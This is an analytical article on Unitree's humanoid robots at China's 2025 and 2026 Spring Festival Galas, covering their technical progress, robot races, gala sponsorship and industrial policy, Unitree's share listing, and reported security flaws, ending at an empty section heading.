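Yangko dancers spin, throw and catch handkerchiefs. The robots did this with a device at the end of each arm. One motor kept the handkerchief spinning. A second threw it out and pulled it back in, so the robots probably never had to catch one in free flight, which would have been much harder.

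Unitree used AI training to produce the dance movements. The robots kept their places using laser SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which a robot maps its surroundings while working out its own position on the map. They also had to cope with gaps in the stage floor.

Unitree told Global Times that the robots could "understand" music and adjust their movements to it in real time. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's humanoid robots steal the show at the Spring Festival Gala* repeats the claim. Unitree offered no test of it, and movements timed in advance to a known song would have looked the same to viewers.

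CGTN overstates the change between the two galas when it calls it proof that the industry has moved from "pre-programmed 'puppets'" to autonomous machines. The 2025 robots also had to balance and find their places by laser, and the 2026 robots performed a routine that people had arranged in advance.

### Progress, a smaller robot and different staging

| | YangBOT, 2025 | WuBOT, 2026 | Main reason for the difference |
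|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 16 H1s | 24 G1s and one H2 | Choice of robot |
| Movements | Dance steps, handkerchief spins | Flips, wall run, sparring, weapons | Progress, with help from the smaller body |
| Moving between places | Slow walk | Runs, at a claimed 4 m/s or less | Progress and staging |
| Hands | Two-motor handkerchief device | Fingers that grip and swap weapons | Progress |
| Localization | Laser SLAM | Lidar combined with the robot's sense of its own movement | Progress |
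| Contact with people | Dancers alongside, no reported contact | Sparring, and a student pulling on a staff | Progress and staging |
| Preparation | Three months | Three months | No difference |

The H1 is about a third taller and a third heavier than the G1, so it is roughly two and a half times as hard to flip. It also costs far more. At the prices Zhao gives, 16 H1s cost 10.4 million yuan, while 24 basic G1s cost 2.4 million. The gala G1s must have cost more than the basic model because they had extra equipment, but engineers could still afford to let them fall more often than the H1s.

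The H2 that closed WuBOT with a sword was the closest in size to the H1s of 2025, and like them, it moved slowly. No adult-sized robot did a flip in either act.

The smaller body cannot fully explain the improvement, though. The G1 went on sale in May 2024, eight months before YangBOT, and its 2025 performances were much clumsier than the one at the 2026 gala.

The hands and localization show clearer progress. A device built for one handkerchief trick cannot catch a staff, and a robot can track its position more easily when it only walks than when it has just done a somersault. The technical causes, described earlier, are mostly better training and sensing.

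### "Five to ten times faster"

Wang Xingxing told China Daily that the robots' overall positioning speed, meaning how quickly they reached their places on stage, had improved five- to ten-fold since the year before. If the new speed was 4 metres per second, the old one was between 0.4 and 0.8. People normally walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so this is consistent with the robots' slow walking in YangBOT.

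The ratio compares the top speed of one act with the stage pace of another, so it doesn't mean that Unitree's robots had become five to ten times faster. In August 2025, an H1 averaged about 3.8 metres per second in a 1,500-metre race, according to *Unitree, Beijing Android Center Shine at First 'Robot Olympics'* (Qiao, 2025). The same model had moved slowly around the gala stage seven months earlier, but on an open track with no dancers to avoid, it ran at nearly WuBOT's claimed top speed.

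Travel time also improves less than top speed, because a robot has to accelerate and brake. If it does both at 3 metres per second squared, it covers 10 metres in 3.8 seconds, about five times as fast as a robot walking at half a metre per second, which takes 20 seconds. Over 5 metres, it never reaches top speed and is only about four times as fast. This is still a large gain for a choreographer, since a change of formation no longer takes up a whole verse.

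### A half-marathon, a boxing ring and the first robot games

On 19 April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half-marathon in Beijing. Only four finished within the four hours allowed, according to Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). One robot's head fell off and rolled along the ground. The winner was Tiangong Ultra, from X-Humanoid, a government-backed institute in Beijing. The robot took 2 hours 40 minutes, fell once and used three batteries. It followed a man who ran ahead with a signalling device on his back, and operators with joysticks ran beside most of the others.

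A G1 fell at the half marathon's starting line, and the clip spread widely. Unitree said it had not entered the race and blamed mishandling by another team, according to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025). Unitree also said a client had run the robot without Unitree's algorithms, Bloomberg reports. If so, the fall is better evidence about the client's software than about the G1.

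CMG, the gala's producer, broadcast a Unitree boxing tournament live from Hangzhou on 25 May. Four G1s fought under remote control, in matches of three two-minute rounds. A hit with the hand scored one point and a hit with the leg three, according to Qiao (2025), in *China's Unitree Hosts World's First Android Boxing Contest*. A Unitree employee told Global Times, in *World's first humanoid robot boxing match kicks off in China* (2025), that the robots fought in a "human-machine collaborative way". This probably meant that a person chose the punches and the robot kept its balance.

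At the 2025 combat tournament, one G1 missed a punch and fell over, another got tangled in the ropes, and two became stuck together until the referees pulled them apart. TechNode's *Unitree G1 robots battle in world's first humanoid robot combat tournament* (2025) explains that the organizers judged whether a fallen robot could stand up within eight seconds, and Qiao saw most of them do it within five. Nine months later, the G1 in WuBOT's drunken boxing sprang up from a scripted fall in one movement. The body was the same size, so this is a better sign of progress than any comparison with the H1, though an imperfect one because the falls in the ring were accidents.

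The first World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing in August 2025, with 280 teams. Unitree won 11 medals, four of them gold, according to eWeek's *1st World Humanoid Robot Games*. An H1 won the 1,500 metres, but during the race one robot's head came off on a bend and another robot fell and lost an arm. Several robots did not finish and some never left the start, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *World's First Robot Olympics Features Soccer, Kickboxing and Lots of Falling Down* (2025).

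The 100 metres showed how much the same robot's results could vary. *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing* (Yu, 2025) reports that two H1s ran their semi-finals in nearly 20 seconds. Tiangong Ultra won the final the next day in 21.5 seconds, so the H1s would have beaten it by repeating their semi-final times.

By early February 2026, G1s were also performing at pop concerts. China Daily's *Robots take center stage* (2026) describes six of them in a synchronized routine at a Wang Leehom concert in Chengdu, compared with 24 in WuBOT.

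### Faster than people

Both competitions returned in 2026, and the winning results improved by a factor of about two and a half to three.

| Event | Best in 2025 | Best in 2026 | Improvement | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.5 s | 8.64 s | 2.5 times | 9.58 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.4 s | 2 min 21.6 s | 2.8 times | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 3.2 times | 57 min 20 s |
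| Standing high jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m | 3.0 times | No direct equivalent |

The half-marathon came first, on 19 April. The winning robot, made by the smartphone maker Honor, had liquid cooling and legs about 95 centimetres long. About 40 percent of the robots navigated the course themselves, while people steered the rest, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). A remote-controlled Honor robot finished faster, in 48 minutes 19 seconds. But the rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, as the Beijing government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains, so its official time was about 58 minutes. In 2025, the winner had needed a person to follow. In 2026, one robot still fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

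The second World Humanoid Robot Games opened in Beijing on 22 August with 666 teams and 2,056 robots. Many events banned remote control, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then 8.86, then 8.64, within five days. It also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds.

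Robots don't tire the way people do. The winning robot averaged 10.5 metres per second over 400 metres and 10.6 over 1,500, whereas the human record-holders averaged 9.3 and 7.3. As long as its motors stay cool and its battery holds out, a robot loses hardly any speed over a longer race, and its slow start matters less.

Stopping was harder. Sparks flew from some of the sprinters, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all left on stretchers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). A photograph that WDBO (2026) ran with the same report shows officials putting out a fire on a robot that had hit the barrier at the end of the final. At the winner's average speed of 11.6 metres per second, a robot needs at least 7 metres to stop on a floor with a friction coefficient of 1, and about 23 metres if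 the coefficient is 0.3. The teams seem to have built their robots to reach the finish line because the race rewarded that.

China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) compares the robot's 2.88-metre jump with Javier Sotomayor's 2.45 metres, but Sotomayor had a run-up and the robot jumped from standing. The standing start makes the robot's jump more impressive, if the judges measured both heights in the same way.

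### Unitree's own speed and jump figures

The fastest speed for a Unitree humanoid is the company's own figure of 10 metres per second, which it reported for an H1 in April 2026. China.org.cn's *El nuevo robot humanoide de Unitree salta 2 metros* (2026) calls this a world record, but at most it tied one, because Zhejiang University and the company JingShi Technology had reported the same peak speed in February for a 1.75-metre humanoid called Bolt (China Daily, *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake*, 2026). In August 2025, an H1 had averaged only 3.8 metres per second, though over a long distance, so Unitree had probably changed the hardware as well as the software.

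In a company video, the August prototype, nicknamed "Superman", reached 12.66 metres per second and jumped two metres from standing. Its top speed is slightly above Usain Bolt's, which was a little over 12 metres per second. Unitree told Yicai that it had spent just over three months on the robot.

Tiangong Ultra may well have been faster. Unitree's figure is a peak speed, which a robot has to hold only for a moment, while Tiangong Ultra's 8.64 seconds includes the time it spent accelerating. If it accelerated evenly for two seconds and then held its speed, its top speed was about 13.1 metres per second. It also ran against other robots, at a time and place its makers did not choose.

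The two-metre jump is the more striking result for anyone who watched WuBOT. By the earlier estimate, a G1 could not raise its centre of mass that far with its legs alone, which is why the gala robots needed a launcher. If Unitree measured the jump the same way, six months later it had a different, unfinished robot whose legs could do it.

### The H2-X and its broken leg

Unitree unveiled the H2-X on 21 October 2026 under the name "Kung Fu Legend Guardian". It is a version of the adult-sized H2 for security and rescue work, and Unitree says it can run for up to eight hours, compared with three for the H2. In the launch video, the robot shields a person from an attacker and lifts the front of a car, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X 'Kung Fu Legend Guardian'* (2026). It also kicks in a car door and does a flip off a platform about four metres high.

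The flip showed an adult-sized Unitree robot doing acrobatics, which neither gala had done. It also tested the legs severely. A robot whose centre of mass falls four metres lands at 8.9 metres per second. If the H2-X weighs 70 kilograms, like the H2, it lands with about 2,700 joules of kinetic energy, four times that of a G1 coming down from a two-metre launch.

The next day, at a conference in Hangzhou, the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg. Unitree had not commented when Global Times reported the accident three days later, so the cause is unknown. Users of the social network Weibo variously blamed the movement algorithms, the rigidity of the structure and a lack of testing. Earlier hard landings could also have weakened the leg. Some users thought Unitree should minimize such errors even in a robot not yet in mass production, while others called them a natural part of technical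 progress. Unitree's shares rose 20 percent the day after the accident.

The video shows that the robot could land a four-metre drop at least once, and the failure shows that it could also break on what looks like an easier move. Neither result would be surprising if the robot landed, say, nine flips out of ten.

### How often the robots fail

Nobody has published that number for the H2-X or for the robots in WuBOT. Races and launch videos show the best a robot can do. The 100-metre record counts only Tiangong Ultra's fastest run, and a company can cut every failed take from a video. Liu describes the 2026 gala as an advance from "movable" to "stable", but a good performance on one night is limited evidence of stability.

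A successful performance is only limited evidence that the robots are reliable. A standard rule in statistics is that if a robot does something n times without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95 percent confidence level. If all 24 G1s took part in WuBOT's opening backflip and landed it, their failure rate per flip could still have been as high as about 12 percent. They would have had to land about 300 in a row to show that it was below 1 percent. The rehearsals may have provided that many attempts, but Unitree hasn't released the results.

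The laboratory results for the G1 are more informative in this respect because Wang and colleagues counted their failures, two in 55 flips. Sports events could provide similar figures. In the 2026 half-marathon, a judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded its rule violations, battery swaps and penalties. If the organizers also recorded falls and repairs, and published the records for every entrant, including dropouts, buyers could compare how far each model runs between failures.

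Jonathan Hurst, a professor of robotics at Oregon State University, told the Associated Press during the 2026 games that true progress would show in warehouses and factories "where humanoids do work autonomously for hours" (The Journal, 2026). A robot there has to repeat an ordinary movement thousands of times. A failure rate of 1 percent would be excellent for a backflip, but in a warehouse it would mean dropping one box in every hundred.

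## Why a national gala put robots on stage, and what the companies gained

Four Chinese companies took humanoids to the 2026 gala, and Chinese media reported a price of around 100 million yuan per act. China's leaders want a humanoid industry, and the gala is the country's most visible stage. The companies wanted orders and investors, and Unitree was preparing to sell shares.

### Technology at the gala

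The gala first aired in 1983, and the state broadcaster has used it for decades to show off national technology. Georg Stieler, head of robotics at a technology consultancy, gave the space programme, drones and robots as examples in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. The 2018 gala included a comedy sketch about a Chinese-built railway in Kenya. Robots had appeared by 2016, when 540 small humanoids from Shenzhen's UBTech danced in formation.

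Xinhua traces the gala's advertising from bicycles and liquor to home appliances and internet services, so the ads have roughly followed whichever industry had money to spend. In 2026, robots performed in the show, and their makers had also signed commercial deals with it.

According to Reuters, humanoids featured prominently in each of the first three sketches. Robots from MagicLab appeared in the opening act and did a Thomas flare, a gymnastics move in which the legs swing in circles while the hands support the body. Six of them later danced with pop singers to the song "We Are Made in China".

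Four robots from Noetix acted in a comedy sketch that referred back to one from 1996, in which the actress Cai Ming played a clumsy robot. This time she acted alongside real robots, including a lifelike copy of herself that Noetix built in 30 days. The plot favored human warmth over machines. Galbot's robot did household chores in the short film described earlier.

### Who chose the acts, and what a place cost

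CMG answers to the Communist Party's propaganda department. It vetted the robot companies extensively, with background checks that Caixin's *China's Robot-Makers Rush to Clinch Spring Festival Gala Spotlight* (2026) calls invasive. CMG has not published its criteria.

Caixin reports that a single robot act cost more than 100 million yuan and advertising packages cost 17 to 60 million. Sixth Tone's *China's Robot Makers Pay Millions for Spring Festival Gala Stage* (2026), citing other Chinese media, gives 60 to 100 million for an act and 17 to 44 million for product placement. Neither reports what any one company paid, so Unitree's fee is unknown.

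Caixin reports that Unitree and UBTech appeared in earlier years without paying a direct fee, but faced limits on using the gala's name in their promotion. UBTech, for example, could not call itself a "partner" or use the gala's trademark. In 2026, Galbot became the gala's official "embodied AI robot partner". The companies therefore probably paid partly for the right to advertise their appearance afterwards.

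If Unitree did pay 100 million yuan, the fee was about 6 percent of its 2025 revenue, or the price of roughly a thousand basic G1s. That is only about 0.3 yuan for each of the 325 million people in the average live audience, but hardly any of them were going to buy a humanoid, since even Unitree sold only a few thousand in all of 2025. The fee makes more sense as a way to reach the few investors, officials and business customers who were watching.

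CMG also had a financial interest in two of the four companies it put on stage. According to Caixin, one of its funds joined a 300-million-yuan financing round for Noetix in October 2025 and a 300-million-dollar round for Galbot in December. Caixin adds that companies may have paid some of the fees in shares, but there is no evidence that these two stakes were payment for a slot.

### What the policy documents contain

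The government's interest in humanoids is older than YangBOT. The table lists the main national documents.

| Date | Document | What it contains on robots | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Industry ministry's guidelines on humanoid robots | A plan for the whole industry, from parts to finished robots | Mass production by 2025, a reliable supply chain by 2027 |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang's government work report | First mention of embodied intelligence in such a report, as one of several "industries of the future" | More funding, with no amount for robots |
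| August 2025 | State Council's "AI Plus" guidelines | Intelligent robots, listed with phones, cars and other smart devices | Smart devices and AI agents in more than 70 percent use by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 |
| October 2025 | Communist Party's proposals for the 15th five-year plan (2026–30) | Embodied intelligence as a new source of growth, beside quantum technology, nuclear fusion and 6G | No number for robots |

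Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, calls the gala a "prime-time industrial signal" and points to its timing, a few weeks before the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the five-year plan in March 2026. She explains that the government sees robots as a way to offset an ageing population and to build "new quality productive forces", its term for productivity gains from advanced technology.

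No target in the table sets a number of humanoids. China could meet the percentages in the "AI Plus" guidelines with phones, cars and software alone. Companies and local officials can tell from these documents which industries the leadership favours, but they have to work out the details themselves.

Local governments soon followed. Xinhua reported in February 2025 that Beijing had listed humanoid robots among 20 industries of the future, and that Guangdong, Sichuan and Shanxi had promised to develop embodied intelligence. The gala was the biggest event where officials displayed robots, but there were others. In Hubei, ten models of humanoid robot lined up outside the hall where the province's leaders held their first meeting of the new year.

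Public funding for robotics is hard to measure because most of the public funds also cover other fields. In March 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, announced a 20-year state venture capital fund for AI, quantum technology, hydrogen and other fields. The agency expected the fund to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. Beijing's city government has a 10-billion-yuan fund specifically for robotics.

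The industry ministry also set up a committee in late 2025 to write standards for humanoids and embodied intelligence, with Wang Xingxing as one of its vice-chairs. Unitree therefore has a say in the rules it and its competitors will have to follow. On 30 November 2026, the science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot research. According to Yicai, they require that people always be able to supervise and stop a robot.

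### A front-row seat and a jump in orders

On 17 February 2025, less than three weeks after YangBOT, Xi Jinping held a symposium for private companies, the first such meeting since 2018. Wang Xingxing sat in the front row with the heads of the carmaker BYD and the electronics company Huawei (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'*). By Reuters' count, Xi met five founders of robotics start-ups in the year before WuBOT, compared with four each from the much larger electric vehicle and semiconductor industries.

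Unitree's revenue reached 1.7 billion yuan in 2025, more than four times the 2024 figure. Sixth Tone, citing Chinese media, reports that state-linked orders increased after the dance. Asia Society's *China 5* (2026) also credits Unitree's "breakout moment" at the 2025 gala with surging orders and large investments.

If a gala appearance brings in orders, there should also be some sign of this after WuBOT. The table shows Unitree's quarterly revenue, calculated from the company's reported totals and growth rates.

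| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 251 million yuan | 423 million yuan | 68% |
| April to June | about 525 million yuan | about 729 million yuan | 39% |
| July to September | 391 million yuan | 665 million yuan | 70% |

Unitree brought in more in the first full quarter after the 2025 gala than in all of 2024 (about 393 million yuan). The same quarter of 2026 had the slowest growth in the table. This may be partly because the year-earlier quarter was so strong, and because some customers probably order months before Unitree delivers. Still, it is hard to find a second jump in these figures. The 2025 dance introduced an almost unknown company to the country, and by 2026 most potential buyers had already heard of it.

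The 2025 jump cannot be attributed to the dance alone either. The G1 had gone on sale only the year before, at a price many university laboratories could afford, and public funding for robotics was growing.

### The Shanghai listing

Asia Society calls the gala a "super roadshow". A roadshow is a tour on which a company presents itself to investors before selling shares. Unitree sold shares six months after the WuBOT performance. Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) reports that the company issued 40.45 million shares and raised 6.099 billion yuan, about 900 million dollars. The money is for AI models, robot hardware, new products and a factory.

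Some Chinese reports, including *人形机器人第一股跌幅一度超9% 大跌事出有因？* (林, 2026), give 4.202 billion yuan instead. The higher figure must be correct for the sale, because 40.45 million shares at the offer price of 150.80 yuan come to 6.1 billion yuan. The lower figure may be what Unitree originally planned to raise for those projects.

Unitree's offer price was 219 times earnings per share, and investors then bid it much higher, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). That multiple implies a yearly profit of about 280 million yuan, so a gala fee of 100 million yuan would have been more than a third of the company's profit.

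| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offer price | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 yuan | | 61 billion yuan |
| 19 August, opening | 1,100 yuan | 7.3 times | 445 billion yuan |
| 19 August, close | 845 yuan | 5.6 times | 342 billion yuan |
| 20 August, close | 687 yuan | 4.6 times | 278 billion yuan |
| 26 August, close | 591.53 yuan | 3.9 times | 239 billion yuan |
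| 15 October, low | 404.03 yuan | 2.7 times | 163 billion yuan |
| 10 November, high | 809 yuan | 5.4 times | 327 billion yuan |
| 1 December, close | about 746 yuan | 4.9 times | 302 billion yuan |

Unitree's share price fell 18.7 percent on its second day of trading, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics shares plunge 18% on 2nd trading day* (2026). After a week, the company had lost more than 200 billion yuan of its peak value, and Ma (2026), in *Unitree sheds over 200b yuan in first trading week*, put the shares at about 877 times earnings, against an industry average of 39. 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026) reports that the share price then doubled from its October low of 404.03 yuan to 809 yuan in 18 trading days.

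The first-day rise of 460 percent is a poor measure of what the gala was worth. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that large first-day gains are common in China, where regulators tend to keep offer prices low. Unitree also sold only a tenth of its shares, and a small supply makes a price easier to push up. The company received 6.1 billion yuan for shares that were worth 34 billion by the end of the day, and the difference went to the investors who had been allotted them.

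New export controls set off the fall in the share price on 1 December. The commerce ministry and the customs administration had announced the evening before that exporters of certain legged robots would need a licence from 29 December. 易 (2026) reports in *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？* that the shares closed 8.04 percent lower. The controls cover legged robots that meet any one of seven criteria, such as a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour or a range of 15 kilometres.

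The export controls mainly target industrial robot dogs. They exempt two-legged robots that can't be combined into a controlled type, so Unitree can probably still export the G1. But Yicai reports that the controls also cover some motion-control and navigation technology for all legged robots, which might include software like that behind WuBOT. Unitree earned 43.65 percent of its main revenue abroad in 2025, but Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs account for only about 10 percent of its 2026 revenue, which suggests that the direct damage will be limited.

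### How direct is the pipeline?

Stieler told Reuters that the gala stands out for "the directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle". He said that companies that appear on its stage receive government orders, investor attention and market access in return.

Policy seems to explain why the show included robots. The industry ministry had backed humanoids for more than a year before Unitree's robots danced at the 2025 gala, and a producer who answers to the propaganda department would know what the leadership wanted to see.

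Willingness to pay probably had a good deal to do with which robot companies appeared in the main gala. Caixin's *Robots Take the Stage at China's Spring Festival Gala* (2026) reports that the four that appeared had each signed a deal. AgiBot was absent, although Xinhua cites an industry report that ranked it first in the world for humanoid shipments in 2025, so officials are unlikely to have simply picked the most important companies. AgiBot streamed its own show, "Agibot Night", a week before the gala, and EngineAI, another rival, staged a robot combat league. Unitree had not planned to take part until its management changed its mind.

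Beijing's robot games are a better example of a government plan leading directly to a public event. The city government promised the games in its work report at the start of 2025, and they took place that August.

A gala appearance also brings rewards less reliably than Stieler's description implies. Unitree's robot dogs performed at the 2021 gala, and the public took little notice. AgiBot sold more than 5,100 humanoids in 2025, about as many as Unitree, without appearing in that year's gala. The heads of BYD and Huawei did not need a gala performance to get front-row seats at Xi's symposium. The gala certainly made Unitree more famous and probably sped up its rise, but a company could do very well without it.

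The gala appearances and the orders may also share a cause. A government that wants humanoids will put them on television, fund the laboratories that buy them and invite their makers to meetings. State-linked orders would then rise after an appearance even if no official had watched it. Separating the effect of the appearance from that of government support would require comparing companies of similar size that did and didn't appear, and four companies in one year are too few for that.

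### Propaganda or advertising

Some Chinese commentators are open about the political purpose. Liu, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the robots' appearance as a "strategic public event" and a symbolic display of technological strength, in which martial arts represented tradition. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that the performances had turned jargon such as "embodied AI" into a "visceral, national experience". The political message of a song called "We Are Made in China" is also clear.

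The argument that it was ordinary marketing rests on the fees. Noetix and MagicLab want to sell to consumers, and Caixin describes the gala as a critical opportunity for such companies. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told Reuters that in an early market "attention becomes a resource". Zhao also said that humanoids are the kind of robot that the public and officials find easiest to understand.

The two readings are reasonably compatible. CMG chose a theme that suited the leadership and then sold places within it. It would not need background checks if it were only selling airtime, or fees if it only wanted to spread a message. Sponsors buy places at big events everywhere, but organizers elsewhere rarely report to a ruling party or own part of their sponsors.

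Either way, viewers saw what the robots do best. Lizzi Lee cautions in Asia Society's commentary that the acts mostly reflected progress in movement rather than general reasoning, and that the practical uses of humanoids are still disputed. A company that paid for its slot and a broadcaster that wants to impress the country have little reason to mention this.

### The planners' warning

In November 2025, less than three months before WuBOT, planning agency spokesperson Li Chao told a press briefing that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies, about half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research. Sixth Tone summarizes the message as a call to balance speed against the risk of overheating.

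*Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls* (Tangermann, 2026) presents the warning alongside the gala's enthusiasm. The two are less contradictory than they look, because the planners want a few strong companies, and an expensive slot on national television favours companies that already have money. However, the slot may also tempt more newcomers to build dancing robots. CMG and the planning agency are separate bodies with different jobs, which is another reason to be careful about describing a single pipeline.

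The warning seemed more pointed after Unitree's listing. Reuters found that the fall in the company's shares had raised fears of a bubble in China (cited in Dina, 2026, *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%*). Pan Helin, a member of an industry ministry expert committee, told Global Times that the real boom might come next year or in a decade. He pointed out that industrial robots still do better than humanoids in factories, as robot vacuum cleaners do in homes.

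Forecasts for the industry are also hard to reconcile. In early 2025, the Chinese Institute of Electronics expected China's humanoid market to reach about 870 billion yuan by 2030. The research firm IDC expects companies to ship more than 510,000 humanoids worldwide that year. Even if all of them went to China, each would have to bring in about 1.7 million yuan to reach the institute's figure, or 17 times the G1's launch price. The institute's forecast may include software, parts and services, but these would have to cost far more than the robots.

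At the G1's launch price, 510,000 humanoids would cost about 50 billion yuan. Unitree had roughly a third of the world market in 2025, according to the report Xinhua cites in its article on the listing. If it kept that share, it would take in about 16 billion yuan from humanoids in 2030. On 1 December 2026, investors valued the company at more than 18 times that amount. Robot dogs and more expensive humanoids would add to its revenue, but competition from some of the other 150 companies would push prices down.

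## Foreign reactions and security concerns

Foreign opinion matters to Unitree because the company depends heavily on sales abroad. Foreign viewers responded to the gala clip with admiration, fear and jokes. Five months later, the United States barred new models of foreign-made humanoids from its market. The performance was probably not the reason, since American lawmakers had asked for investigations of Unitree nine months before the gala and researchers had already published serious security flaws in its robots.

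### Reactions to the clip

In *Chinese New Year Robot Kungfu Gala*, Martin collected reactions on X for the Australian news site The Nightly. The warmest was from Evrim Kanbur, whom Martin identifies as a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Kanbur called the show "mind blowing", credited "China speed", and asked readers to imagine the progress after three years if one year had brought this much. That projection is risky because part of the change since 2025 came from switching to a smaller robot, which Unitree can't do again every year. Kanbur also wrote that humanoids first appeared at the gala in 2025, but UBTech's danced there in 2016.

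Professional observers such as Goldman Sachs and Lizzi Lee praised the robots' movement but not their intelligence. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz visited Unitree in Hangzhou later that month and watched its robots perform.

Fear of falling behind China in robotics predates the performance. In January 2026, Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that he expected the toughest competition in humanoids to come from Chinese companies. By July, Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, had raised this fear at a congressional hearing, telling lawmakers that "the same PRC playbook used for drones is now aimed at robotics", according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest, since Tesla is developing its own humanoid and some of the association's members would gain from a ban on Chinese rivals.

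Other people were afraid of the robots themselves. "Our end is near and people call this beautiful," one X user wrote. Many brought up *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a killer robot, and one called it "prophetic". In headlines, Newser called the robots "terrifyingly nimble", Live Science called their moves "creepily impressive", and BGR compared the show to a science fiction nightmare. Unlike the film's robot, which hunts people on its own, the gala robots followed a routine that people had arranged. AI-generated videos of robot soldiers circulated in the following days and probably made the fear worse.

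Some viewers dismissed the act as a stage trick or said it was pre-programmed, which was true of the choreography but not of the robots' balance. One X user joked that the robots had mastered kung fu but still couldn't fold laundry, though Galbot's robot had folded clothes in the gala's short film that evening.

Martin quotes only a handful of posts, and people with strong feelings are the most likely to post. The posts show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

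### The robots on "America's Got Talent"

Chow (2026) reports in *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them* that eight G1s danced with Wu Yufei, a dancer from Sichuan province, on the NBC talent contest "America's Got Talent" in its season premiere on 2 June 2026. The studio audience gave them a standing ovation, and all four judges voted to send the act through. Simon Cowell, usually hard to please, called it "nuts, but brilliant".

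The show's previous season averaged close to 6 million viewers an episode. The gala's average live audience was more than 50 times larger, but few of those viewers were American.

The robots returned on 8 September with a routine inspired by martial arts. According to People's Daily Online's *Unitree robots dazzle America's Got Talent with martial arts* (2026), they performed with Chinese dancers to "Lit", a song by the Chinese pop star Zhang Yixing (Lay Zhang).

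The act went on to reach the final. Li and Li (2026), in *As humanoid robots grow more capable, what sets human performers apart?*, describe eight robots flipping long sleeves in front of an ink-wash landscape. The G1s knelt, rolled and did front flips, while G1-Ws, which have wheels on their legs, made sliding turns. Li and Li credit the act to Dance Home, a dance company from Chengdu, and report that it was the first Chinese team to reach the final in the show's 21 seasons. WuBOT was still much more ambitious, with three times as many robots, a wall run and a launched somersault.

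Analysts told Chow that a gap was opening between the American public and its lawmakers. The studio audience's applause is weak evidence for that, because someone can enjoy a dancing robot without wanting one in a power station.

Chinese state media publicized the American audience's applause. People's Daily Online republished a one-sentence Global Times item about the September performance, with a headline that the robots had "dazzled" the show. In October, Xinhua followed with a feature that China Daily published as *How Chinese robot dancers find their rhythm on American TV show* (2026). Li and Li quoted a description of the audience's response as "enthusiastic". Chow, writing for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, reported both the ovation and the attempts to ban the robots in one story. Global Times covered the American restrictions in a separate business article, in which Chinese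 analysts predicted that they could backfire.

### Security flaws in Unitree's robots

The best-documented concern is that Unitree or an outsider could access a robot through its network connection. Researchers published three sets of findings on this in 2025.

In spring 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service on the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. They said the service let Unitree connect to the robots and to other devices on the same network. Unitree denied building a deliberate backdoor, called the problem a vulnerability and said it had fixed it.

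The findings can't show what Unitree intended. Engineers often build remote access into a product for repairs, and an undisclosed maintenance channel looks much like a backdoor. The risk to the customer is the same either way, because anyone who gains control of the service can use the channel.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in two humanoids, the H1 and the G1, and two robot dogs. Someone within short wireless range could take full control of a robot, which could then take over others nearby. The H1 had danced at the 2025 gala, and the G1 would perform in WuBOT in February 2026. A stage performance is close to the worst case for such a flaw, because dozens of robots stand within a few metres of one another.

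That same month, the two researchers and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches reported that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They also showed that an attacker could use the robot to attack other computers.

Unitree at first declined to comment on the September findings. At the end of the month, it said on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers. It hasn't said whether the gala robots had those fixes, though its engineers had more than four months to install them.

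These findings show what an attacker or the manufacturer could do, but not that Chinese intelligence has used a Unitree robot to spy on anyone. Security researchers also find serious flaws in connected devices from other countries, including the United States. But a takeover is more serious in a humanoid than in a camera because the attacker gains control of a 35-kilogram machine that can run and kick.

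As a Chinese company, Unitree is also subject to the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations to support and assist the state's intelligence work. If the authorities demanded data that a robot had sent back to China, Unitree would have little room to refuse, whatever its intentions. Foreign customers therefore have to consider what data leaves the robot as well as whether the company seems trustworthy.

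### Armed robot dogs and the pledge of 2022

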